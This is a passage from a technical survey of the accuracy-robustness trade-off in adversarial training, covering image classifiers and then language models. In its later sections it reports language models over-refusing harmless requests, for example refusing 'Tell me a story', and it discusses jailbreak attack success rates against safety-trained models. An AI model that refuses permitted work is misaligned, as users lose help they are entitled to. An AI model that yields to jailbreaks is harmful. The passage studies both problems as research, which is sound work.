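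These constructions prove that simplicity can cause the trade-off, but they are weak evidence that it does so for image networks. Nakkiran concedes that a puzzle this hard is unlikely to occur in nature. The proposal still fits the finding by Mądry and colleagues that larger networks are more robust.

### Classes with a gap between them

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang and colleagues argue that photographs are unlike the data in Tsipras and colleagues' task. They call data *r-separated* if inputs of different classes are always at least 2$r$ apart. For such data, they define a classifier that chooses the class closest to the input. After a perturbation smaller than $r$, an input is less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the classifier still chooses correctly. Its clean and robust accuracy are therefore both 100%.

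The conflicts above arise only in data without this gap between classes. Neighbouring strips touch, and normal distributions overlap however far apart their means are. But in the four image datasets that Yang and colleagues measured, images of different classes were at least three times the usual perturbation radius apart.

The proof does not provide a training method. It uses the distance to a class, which nobody can compute because it covers every image that could belong to the class, not just those in the training set. A gap between the measured images also does not guarantee a gap between all possible images, although Yang and colleagues point out that close pairs must be rare if none appear in the test sets. That is a good argument about accuracy on those test sets, but a weaker one about whether the perturbed images' labels are still correct, for the reasons given in the section on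 misplaced boundaries.

### Classes without a gap

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) analyse the opposite situation, in which data occur everywhere, including at the border between two classes. The best clean classifier, the Bayes classifier, picks the more likely label at each point. They compare its boundary with the boundary that minimises robust error when any division of the space into two regions is allowed.

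They measure the difference by the *Hausdorff distance*, which is the farthest that any point in one classifier's region lies from the other classifier's region. Within any bounded part of the space, this distance is at most

$$C\sqrt{\epsilon} \ \text{ if the Bayes boundary may have corners,} \qquad C\epsilon \ \text{ if it is smooth.}$$

The TRADES identity helps explain these rates. For a small ε, the boundary error is roughly proportional to ε times the size of the boundary, because it depends on how much data lies in a thin layer there. Minimising robust error therefore favours a smaller boundary, even if that causes some clean errors.

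Suppose one class fills a disc of radius 1. Shrinking the disc's radius by $t$ shortens the boundary by 2π$t$, which reduces the error from perturbations of size up to ε by about 2πε$t$. It also adds about π$t^2$ of clean error. This increase is small because the two labels are almost equally likely near the boundary, so mistakes there add little error. The total error is lowest at $t$ = ε. At a sharp corner, rounding off the tip at scale $r$ reduces the perturbation error by an amount proportional to ε$r$ and adds clean error proportional to $r^3$. These balance when $r$ is about √ε. With ε = 0.01, the smooth boundary moves by about 0.01 and the corner by roughly 0.1.

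The theorem has several conditions:

- There are two classes, and some data occur at every point of the space.
- How common each class is varies continuously, and near the boundary its rate of change is limited.
- Moving away from the boundary, the lead of the more likely label grows at least in proportion to the distance. This rules out regions where the labels are tied.

The distance between two boundaries can overstate or understate the accuracy lost. In the disc example, the boundary moves by ε but the clean error rises by only about πε², which is far smaller. In high dimensions, though, a thin layer can hold most of the data. If points are spread evenly through a 3,072-dimensional ball, almost all of them lie in the outermost 1% of the radius.

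The constant $C$ also matters, because Morris and colleagues find that for smooth boundaries it is typically proportional to the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the bound is therefore 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, times a further constant. Two images can be at most 1 apart in ℓ∞, so the bound rules nothing out unless that further constant is below about 0.01. The result is still a real improvement on the earlier rate of $ε^{1/(d+2)}$, which hardly shrinks with ε in 3,072 dimensions.

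These results assume unlimited data. With a finite training set, the same rates hold with high probability once the number of examples reaches about $\epsilon^{-Cd}$, where this $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. Even with $C = 1.5$, CIFAR-10's dimensions and usual radius would require around $10^{6900}$ images. If images really varied in only 20 dimensions, the same formula would give about $10^{45}$, but the theorem doesn't cover that case because it requires data at every point of the space. A network might need far fewer examples than the proof requires, but nothing in the theorem suggests that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough.

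### How large is the cost now?

The scores below come from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table as of April 2026, at or very near an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The bottom row is a combination of networks from *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*.

| Entry | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 94.8% |
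| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.1% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | 31.8% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (leader) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | 27.2% |

TRADES lost almost ten points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training, and the current leader loses 1.1 points. Most of the leader's remaining failures under attack are boundary errors, meaning it classifies the unperturbed images correctly.

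The 1.1-point gap understates the loss of clean accuracy, because the ordinary network in the table is not an especially good one. The TRADES paper reports one with 95.29% accuracy, and large ordinary networks pretrained on hundreds of millions of other photographs have exceeded 99%. Against the best ordinary models, the gap is closer to six points. The leader also had far more training images and a much bigger architecture than the ordinary network in the table. A fair measurement would train the same architecture on the same images with and without attacks, which the leaderboard does not do.

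In the table, the adaptive-smoothing entry has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary network. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) blends the predicted probabilities of an accurate network and a robust one. Suppose the robust network has a weight of 0.75 and gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and a wrong class 0.2. Even if an attack makes the accurate network give that wrong class a probability of 1, the blend gives the correct class 0.45 and the wrong class 0.40. On an unperturbed image where the robust network gives a wrong class a slightly higher probability than the correct one, the accurate network can correct the error if it is confident in the correct class.

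This works only if the robust network keeps a large probability margin throughout the ball. The paper estimates that its robust network's probabilities change by at most about 4 per unit of ℓ∞ distance on average, or about 0.125 over a distance of 8/255. The blend still trades some robustness for clean accuracy. Its robust part uses the same architecture and number of synthetic images as the entry *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, which has 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. If it is the same network, blending gains 2.0 points of clean accuracy and loses 2.6 points of robust accuracy.

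The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy varies with the dataset and the radius. On CIFAR-100, the top model on RobustBench has only 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues used a radius of little more than 1/255. Their adversarially trained network had 90.3% clean accuracy and 82.3% under ten steps of PGD, compared with 93.5% and 7.9% for an ordinarily trained network. A network trained using TRADES, with a low weight on the robustness term, came within 1.2 points of the ordinary network on clean images and had 79.9% accuracy under attack.

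### Too little data

If a robust and accurate classifier exists for photographs, training evidently fails to find it. To find out why, Yang and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on both training and test images. It withstood PGD on about 93% of the training images but only 44% of the test images. The network was complex enough to be robust on images it had seen, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new ones. This suggests that the main obstacle is not that networks are too simple.

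They then added dropout, which usually improves generalisation. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised TRADES's robustness by two to four points and its clean accuracy by less than one. For ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robustness. Because dropout improved both accuracies for TRADES, the TRADES networks trained without it were not at the limit of what is possible.

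Extra data has the same effect on a larger scale. RobustBench lists two models from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* with the same large architecture. The one trained without extra images reached 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy, and the one trained with them reached 91.10% and 65.87%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data. It measures robustness with certificates rather than attacks, and concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise well.

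More data does not always close the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary training, however. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studies linear classifiers on features like the weak ones of Tsipras and colleagues. A robust classifier should ignore any feature that favours the correct class by less than ε on average, because the attacker can reverse it. With little data, neither training method can reliably identify these features. With more data, ordinary training uses them more consistently while robust training ignores them more consistently, so the gap on clean inputs keeps growing. If every useful feature favours the correct class by more than ε, the gap eventually shrinks to zero, sometimes after growing first.

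Chen and colleagues measure the gap with a simple linear loss rather than accuracy, so their results may not carry over directly. But Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real networks. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but lowered it when they used the full datasets. The leaderboard can't settle the matter, because it shows how extra images affect robust networks but not how the same images would affect ordinary ones.

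### Larger networks

Size seems to help robustness more than clean accuracy. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* trained three networks of increasing size with 100 million synthetic images each:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |

From the smallest model to the largest, robust accuracy rises by 7.6 points and clean accuracy by 1.4. This is consistent with Nakkiran's argument that robustness needs a more complex classifier. The returns diminish, however. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* used one million synthetic images and reports that increasing the depth from 70 layers to 106 added only 0.4 points of robust accuracy and no clean accuracy.

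Wen, Li and Jia (2020) suggest why clean accuracy suffers even in networks with plenty of capacity in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*. They adversarially trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 at three perturbation radii. As the radius grew, each layer stretched its inputs more evenly in all directions, and the logit margins of test images concentrated around zero. Adversarial training damps the network's response to attacks but also appears to damp its response to real differences between classes, so more images end up slightly on the wrong side of the boundary.

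The smaller logit margins may only reflect smaller scores, but the misclassified images are real errors. Wen and colleagues also found that the gap between training and test loss narrowed as the radius grew, whereas Yang and colleagues found large gaps in accuracy. These findings are compatible because a larger radius makes even the training images harder to fit. A network can therefore have a smaller gap because it does worse on both sets. In that case the network is too constrained, and dropout would probably not help.

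### Images with disputed labels

More data or a larger network cannot remove a conflict that comes from the labels. If a perturbation of 8/255 changes an image's true class, no classifier can be right about both the attacked image, which keeps its original label, and an unperturbed image that looks the same. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would reach only about 90% accuracy under attack, which suggests that such cases exist at this standard radius, at least when the attack targets a robust network.

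That does not mean that a robust network must lose ten points of clean accuracy. Robustness forces an error on clean images only if real, unperturbed images lie close to the attacked ones, and in CIFAR-10 no two images of different classes are nearly that close. The attacked images that people relabel may lie in parts of image space where photographs almost never occur. A network could then mislabel those images, which would lower its robust accuracy as judged by people, but keep nearly all of its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

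## Is it enough to resist most perturbations in the ball?

Resisting most perturbations is enough when the perturbations are random, but it gives almost no protection against an attacker who searches for the ones that cause errors. Networks trained only on random perturbations keep nearly all of their clean accuracy, but standard attacks still fool them on almost every image.

Robust accuracy counts an input as a failure if the classifier errs at even one point in its ball. *Probabilistic robustness* instead measures how much of the ball the classifier gets right. With $h$ for the classifier's answer and δ for a perturbation drawn at random from the ball, usually uniformly, it is

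$$PR(x) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[h(x+\delta) = y\big].$$

An input passes at tolerance ρ if this probability is at least 1 − ρ.

An input can resist almost all perturbations in the ball and still be very close to the decision boundary. The first section's linear classifier has a weight of size 1 on each of 3,072 pixel values. At a radius of 8/255, an attacker can shift its score by about 96, but random pixel changes mostly cancel out, so they shift the score with a standard deviation of about 1. An input with a score of 3.1 therefore keeps its label in 99.9% of the ball, but its ℓ∞ margin is 3.1/3072, or about 0.26/255, which is 3% of the radius.

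### Training on the worst share of the ball

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, train for this goal directly. They want to minimise the share of inputs that fail at tolerance ρ:

$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\Pr_\delta[h(x+\delta) \ne y] > \rho\big\}\Big].$$

This count has no useful gradient, so they replace it with the average loss over the worst share ρ of the ball. Finance uses the same quantity under the name *conditional value at risk* (CVaR):

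$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \min_{\alpha}\; \alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\max\{0,\, L(x+\delta, y) - \alpha\}\big].$$

The best α is the loss that only a share ρ of the perturbations exceed. For each image, the algorithm draws random perturbations instead of running an attack, adjusts α in a few small steps, and then updates the network to reduce the losses above α.

If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, CVaR equals the misclassified share of the ball divided by ρ, up to a maximum of 1. With ρ = 1%, an input with errors in 0.5% of its ball has a CVaR of 0.5, although it passes the original test. CVaR therefore penalises errors that the tolerance would allow.

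Small tolerances are hard to train for because the algorithm uses only 20 perturbations per image. Twenty random points have only an 18% chance of hitting a region that fills 1% of the ball.

Robey and colleagues also prove that the loss in accuracy can vanish as the number of dimensions, $d$, grows. They study linear classifiers and ℓ2 balls, with two classes whose inputs are normally distributed. For any fixed tolerance above zero, the gap between the best probabilistically robust error and the best clean error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. With zero tolerance, the gap remains, as in some of the trade-off theorems in the previous section.

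This is because the weaker goal is easy to meet in high dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary whose distance from the centre is 5.6% of the ball's radius cuts off just 0.1% of the ball's volume. A classifier can therefore meet a tolerance of 0.1% with a margin about 18 times smaller than full robustness requires.

Their CIFAR-10 experiment used uniform noise and PGD attacks, both at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255:

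| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD | Images that pass at ρ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| PGD training | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| TRADES | 80.42% | 48.54% | 78.65% |
| CVaR | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

CVaR training lowers clean accuracy by about half a point and gives the best result under noise. The paper reports that it leads every baseline under noise by more than six points, but the paper's table lists DALE, an adversarial training method, at 82.90%, which makes the lead 5.7 points. Under PGD, the CVaR network is no better than one with no defence.

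The last column covers all test images, including those the network misclassifies without noise. Divided by clean accuracy, the pass rate is about 94% for CVaR and 98% for PGD training. CVaR's lead over PGD training therefore comes from its higher clean accuracy.

### Training on the deepest error

AT-PR, from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, keeps the attack but changes which adversarial example the network trains on:

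1. Run PGD several times from different starting points, to find several adversarial examples for one image.
2. For each one, search for the decision boundary and estimate how far the example lies beyond it.
3. Train on the example that lies farthest beyond the boundary.

That example is at the centre of the largest region where the model misclassifies every point, so correcting it should remove the largest block of errors from the ball.

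MMA and DyART instead train on the nearest crossing of the decision boundary. Suppose an image is at position 0 on a line and the ball's radius is 8. The network misclassifies a thin strip from 2 to 2.5 and a wide region from −5 to −8, so it classifies 78% of the ball correctly. AT-PR would train on a point in the wide region. If this removed all the errors there, accuracy over the ball would rise to 97%, but the margin would still be 2. Training on the nearest crossing would remove the thin strip and raise the margin to 5, but accuracy would rise only to 81%.

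The choice matters less when the boundary is flat. If a flat boundary is at distance $m$ from the image, the deepest error in the ball is $\epsilon - m$ beyond it. Among several flat boundaries, the nearest has the deepest error, so both methods would push the same boundary away. They differ most when the boundary has thin strips or sharp bends.

Based on results from 38 trained networks, the AT-PR paper reports that its method improves probabilistic robustness more than ordinary adversarial training does and harms generalisation less. Later comparisons only partly support this.

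### What PRBench found

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods using 229 networks, ten architectures and seven datasets. They attacked each network with PGD, C&W and AutoAttack, and tested each image with 100 random perturbations. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. KL-PGD, a variant of adversarial training that they introduce, searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's own prediction, then trains on the correct label.

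| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Pass at ρ = 1%, of correct images | Pass at ρ = 1%, of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 98.24% | 84.8% |
| PGD training | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | 82.2% |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 98.22% | 81.9% |
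| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 98.14% | 85.9% |

*PRBench* counts only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, on the grounds that keeping a wrong answer stable is not robustness. Adversarial training performs best by that measure, and the paper suggests there may be little practical need for separate methods.

The last column is that score multiplied by clean accuracy, which gives the share of all test images that the network gets right both without noise and under at least 99% of the random perturbations. By this measure, training on one random perturbation per image does best, and PGD training does worse than no defence. The gap is larger for ViT-L, a big pretrained network, where the share is 94.9% after ordinary training and 86.5% after PGD training. This share matters to anyone concerned only with small random noise, because an image that the network gets wrong without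 noise is still an error.

Adversarial training does better than training on uniform noise when the test noise is much larger than in training. At a radius of 0.12, almost four times the training radius, the PGD-trained ResNet-18 correctly classifies 94.85% of perturbations of the images it gets right, compared with 70.48% for the network trained on uniform noise. After multiplying by clean accuracy, PGD training still leads by 79.5% to 66.4%. But a network trained on Gaussian noise reaches 79.6%, so the advantage of PGD training depends on which noise the other network was trained on.

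Among the methods that resist AutoAttack, AT-PR has 2.5 points higher clean accuracy than PGD training but 2.3 points lower robustness. KL-PGD is slightly better than AT-PR on both measures and takes 27 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 160 for AT-PR.

CVaR shows again how weak attacks mislead. It keeps 33.45% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but 0.0% under C&W.

The benchmark also reports generalisation gaps, meaning scores on training images minus scores on test images. For accuracy under 20-step PGD, the gap is 27.4 points for AT-PR, 25.0 for PGD training, 16.1 for TRADES and 1.1 for CVaR. These gaps do not support the claim that AT-PR generalises better than ordinary adversarial training. A network trained on uniform noise has a gap of 0.04, but only because attacks succeed on nearly all of its training images too.

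For probabilistic robustness at about 8/255, the gaps between training and test images are 11.7 points for AT-PR, 11.4 for PGD training, 4.8 for uniform noise and 3.9 for CVaR. These gaps must be calculated differently from the scores, because PGD training scores 99.63% on test images, so its gap could be at most 0.37 points. The gaps probably include misclassified images, in which case they mostly reflect the gap in clean accuracy.

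### Weighting down the extreme examples

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) aim to combine an attack with a guarantee about random perturbations. Their method, PAT, starts from a random image, then repeatedly adds noise and takes a gradient step that pulls the image towards the original and towards a high loss. Training then gives slightly less weight to the examples with the highest loss.

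They derive the method from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, which they write in terms of the divergence between two distributions. Most of the terms cancel, leaving a simple inequality:

$$\Pr(\text{error under noise}) \le \frac{\text{average loss under noise}}{\text{lowest loss at any error}}.$$

With cross-entropy, the denominator is at least log 2, about 0.69, because the correct class has a probability of at most one half whenever another class ties with or beats it. An average loss of 0.0069 therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 1%.

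The objective is thus the average loss under random noise, which plain noise training already minimises. The practical version of PAT departs from this theory by using one perturbation per image and weighting each by exp(−β$L$), with a suggested β of 0.001. An example with a loss of 5 then gets 99.5% of the weight of one with a loss of 0. At that setting, PAT is close to unweighted adversarial training with a different search for perturbations.

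The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise columns count only images that the network gets right without noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD | C&W | Noise, scale 0.1 | Noise, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
| PGD training | 82.00% | 45.80% | 44.94% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| AT-PR | 80.33% | 40.58% | 39.23% | 95.25% | 78.22% |
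| PAT | 82.44% | 32.53% | 30.51% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

PAT scores 0.3 points higher than PGD training at the smaller noise scale and 3.6 points higher at the larger, but 13.3 points lower under PGD attack. It has the best noise scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with both architectures tested. However, the comparison omits noise training and CVaR, the obvious baselines for a method with this aim. AT-PR has lower clean accuracy than PGD training in this comparison, while in PRBench its clean accuracy was higher.

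In an ablation on CIFAR-100 at scale 0.2, the weights raised the score of a wide network from 63.98% to 67.12% but barely changed that of a ResNet-18 (59.83% without them and 59.78% with them). If β was 0.001 in these runs, the weights were almost equal, so a three-point effect is surprising. Repeated runs would help rule out chance.

### What the boundary can look like

Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2026), in *It Begins with a Boundary*, find a flaw in Robey and colleagues' objective. The objective assigns no loss to an input if the classifier is right on enough of the ball around it, even if the classifier is wrong on the input itself. A thin spike in the decision boundary can therefore extend to a training image, so that the classifier gets the image wrong without penalty.

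Their correction adds the clean error back in:

$$\text{risk} = \Pr(\text{wrong at } x) + \Pr(\text{right at } x,\ \text{wrong on more than } \rho \text{ of its ball}).$$

This has the same form as the identity behind TRADES, but with a softer second term. For a fixed smooth boundary and a shrinking ball, that term divided by the radius approaches a weighted length of the boundary, as the corresponding term does for adversarial training, so in this limit both methods favour shorter boundaries.

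A hard tolerance can still allow very jagged decision boundaries. Suppose the balls around two images of different classes overlap, and the tolerance ρ is 0.9 times the overlap's share of each ball. The classifier can cut the overlap into arbitrarily fine stripes, as long as each class gets between 40% and 60% of it. Both images then pass, so the stripes add no penalty. CVaR, used in place of the hard cut-off, penalises every misclassified part of the ball. Bungert and colleagues prove that a best classifier exists under CVaR, which they could not prove for the hard cut-off.

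The corrected CVaR objective also connects adversarial training with standard training. As ρ approaches zero, its lowest possible risk approaches that of adversarial training, and as ρ approaches infinity, the objective becomes clean error. Without the correction, the objective approaches zero for every classifier as ρ grows, so it no longer distinguishes better classifiers from worse ones.

In practice, the correction changed little. With training tolerances from 1% to 50% on CIFAR-10, the clean accuracies of the original and corrected versions differed by no more than about one percentage point. Networks trained with either version misclassified some images that they classified correctly under most random perturbations, and the corrected version did not clearly reduce the number of such images. Bungert and colleagues attribute this to estimating CVaR from a limited number of samples.

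Their results also suggest that small tolerances are hard to train for. With the original method, 69.96% of images passed at ρ = 1% when the model was trained at that tolerance, but 81.57% passed when it was trained at 50%.

### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Probabilistic robustness suits disturbances that nobody chooses, such as electronic noise in a camera. The user can set an acceptable error rate, provided that the noise in the test resembles the noise in use. The type of noise matters. In PRBench, when images that the ordinarily trained ResNet-18 classifies correctly are perturbed at a radius of 0.12, it is still right on 47% of uniform perturbations but only 31% of Gaussian ones. Fog or motion blur changes neighbouring pixels together, so a good score on independent pixel noise is weak evidence of robustness to either.

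The acceptable failure rate also depends on how often the classifier runs. If an input fails on 0.1% of perturbations and a camera takes 30 frames per second with fresh noise in each, the classifier makes an error about every 33 seconds. A test with 100 samples can't reliably detect rates that low. Even if the test allows a failure rate of up to 1%, an input that fails on 2% of perturbations still passes about 40% of the time.

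The guarantee fails when someone searches for the exceptions. In the linear example, the gradient points toward the 0.1% of the ball that the classifier gets wrong, and a single step reaches it. An attacker without gradients can try random perturbations, with a 63% chance of finding at least one that works in 1,000 tries and a 95% chance in 3,000.

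## Do these ideas carry over to language models?

Norm-ball training carries over to language models, but the ball surrounds the model's internal numbers rather than the text. This training makes models much more resistant to harmful requests but often less useful. Boundary methods carry over more loosely. The relevant boundary is between requests a model answers and requests it refuses, and training on harmless requests near this boundary can greatly reduce unnecessary refusals.

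### Why text has no small ball

Changing every pixel value by 3% rarely changes what a photograph shows. There is no comparably safe way to change text. Replacing "report" with "send" turns "How do I report a phishing email?" into a request for help with fraud. "What's the best way to let my bank know about a fake message?" shares almost no words with the original question but asks for much the same thing. A ball of all texts that differ from the original by one word would therefore include the fraud request and leave out the harmless rewording.

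Text also can't be changed in small gradient steps. A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and an attack on the text has to try whole replacement tokens. That makes adversarial training slow. R2D2, a 2024 method that trains on altered text, needs 2,570 passes through the model to make one adversarial example.

### Balls around embeddings and activations

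The model's first step is to turn each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that gradient steps can change. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, put an ℓ2 ball around each token's embedding. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), starts with a harmful request $x$, a harmful response $\hat{y}$ and a refusal $y$:

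1. Use ten gradient steps to find the perturbation δ inside the balls that makes the harmful response most likely.
2. Update the model to make the refusal more likely and the harmful response less likely under that perturbation.
3. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

With $E(x)$ for the embeddings and $p_\theta$ for the model's probabilities, the objective is

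$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid E(x)+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Generating one adversarial example takes 20 passes, while R2D2 needs about 128 times as many. The radius of the norm ball is 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding.

In tests on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, the training helped against attacks made of words, even though most points in these balls correspond to no real text. One kind of attack still often succeeded on two of the models. The same fine-tuning without perturbations did not improve robustness. Larger radii gave more robustness but lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under text attacks.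 Their p-value of 0.0075 is what this correlation would produce with only four models, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

Fu and Wang (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They study a simplified, linear version of the network inside a language model and prove an upper bound on its error under attacks on the input. The bound falls as the radius of the embedding balls grows. But it contains a constant that does not shrink, and it covers linear regression rather than conversation, so we cannot use it to predict how much robustness a real model gains.

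*Latent adversarial training* perturbs the activations in later layers too. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) perturbs four layers spread through the network, each with its own ℓ2 limit. The idea is that later layers represent meaning more abstractly, so a small change there may correspond to a large change in wording. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a later version with a radius of 6.0 and 16 PGD steps.

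On Llama 3 8B, the average success rate of six attacks was 19.6% before training. Ordinary training on refusals reduced it to 6.0%, and adding perturbations of embeddings and activations reduced it to 1.8%. The MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones. However, Sheshadri and colleagues manually found prompts that jailbroke the trained model.

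### What the training costs in usefulness

Other experiments found much larger losses. Fu and Wang applied CAT to six models from 2023 and 2024. The table averages their results over six attacks. The win rate is how often another model rated the tested model's answers above those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Win rate, before | Win rate, after |
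|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 64.0% | 41.8% |

Mistral-7B lost 75 points of win rate and Qwen2.5-7B lost 14. Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama 3 model may have lost so little partly because its training penalised any change in its responses to ordinary prompts. They found that this penalty generally worked better than mixing in ordinary conversations.

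Fu and Wang add a term to CAT that evens out how strongly the embedding layer stretches different directions. Vicuna-7B's win rate was 65.1% with this version, up from 36.7% with plain CAT, but attack success also rose, from 7.6% to 10.9%. Llama-3.1-8B did worse on both measures. The new version also reduced the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which may explain some of the increase in Vicuna's win rate.

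*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) also gives hard examples more weight when training language models. Its method, WARDEN, weights each adversarial example by the exponential of its loss divided by an adjustable constant. Adding WARDEN to a variant of CAT cut the average attack success rate on Mistral-7B from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Llama-3-8B, one version reduced attack success to 0%, but the model's score on 40 simple harmless queries fell to 65%. Another version reduced attack success from 6.25% to 4.50% with little loss of usefulness.

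Standard tests can overestimate a model's usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that tests such as MMLU usually leave out the formatting that marks a user's turn in a chat, so a model can score well on them and still refuse most requests in an actual chat. They found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". Its training data phrased harmful requests as blunt commands, and it had learned to refuse requests phrased that way.

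### The refusal boundary

One can define the *refusal boundary* as the set of prompts that a model is equally likely to answer or refuse. The boundary is misplaced if the model refuses harmless requests (*over-refusal*) or answers requests it should refuse (*harmful compliance*).

Researchers cannot measure a prompt's distance from this boundary in words, so they look at the model's activations. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) plots the last layer's activations in two dimensions. Harmful and clearly harmless prompts form separate clusters, and wrongly refused prompts often lie between them. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that models do not effectively separate wrongly refused prompts from malicious ones.

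*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that, in two-dimensional plots, the two kinds of prompt were distinguishable at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat but increasingly overlapped in later layers. Groups that overlap in such a plot may still be separable in the thousands of dimensions it leaves out.

Chen and colleagues also explain how over-refusal can arise even when every training label is correct. For a harmless prompt, let $m$ be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of the helpful answer. This plays the role of a logit margin, with the boundary at zero. If $\bar{g}$ is the average loss gradient from harmful prompts, one training step of size η on those prompts changes $m$ by about

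$$\eta\,(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}}) \cdot \bar{g},$$

where $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ are the gradients for teaching the model to refuse or answer the harmless prompt. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, $\bar{g}$ resembled $g_{\text{refuse}}$ more than $g_{\text{help}}$. Learning to refuse harmful prompts therefore pushed harmless look-alikes towards refusal. The same thing happens in image models when a step that raises one image's margin lowers another's.

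Tests of over-refusal need prompts near the decision boundary. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) reports that its models refused at most 0.1% of MMLU questions. This low rate is reassuring for exam questions, but few of them resemble harmful requests.

### Refusals that change under paraphrase

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested whether models treat rewordings of the same request alike. They generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 harmless but risky-sounding prompts, then filtered the results to about 10,700 prompts. For every refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered. They then used the model's embeddings, token probabilities and overall uncertainty about the text to score how differently it processed the refused and answered prompts.

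Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused 4.7% of the prompts, but 40.88% of Mistral's refusals counted as severely inconsistent, compared with 0.40% of Qwen's. Anonto and colleagues conclude that a refusal rate alone doesn't measure how erratic a model's refusal boundary is.

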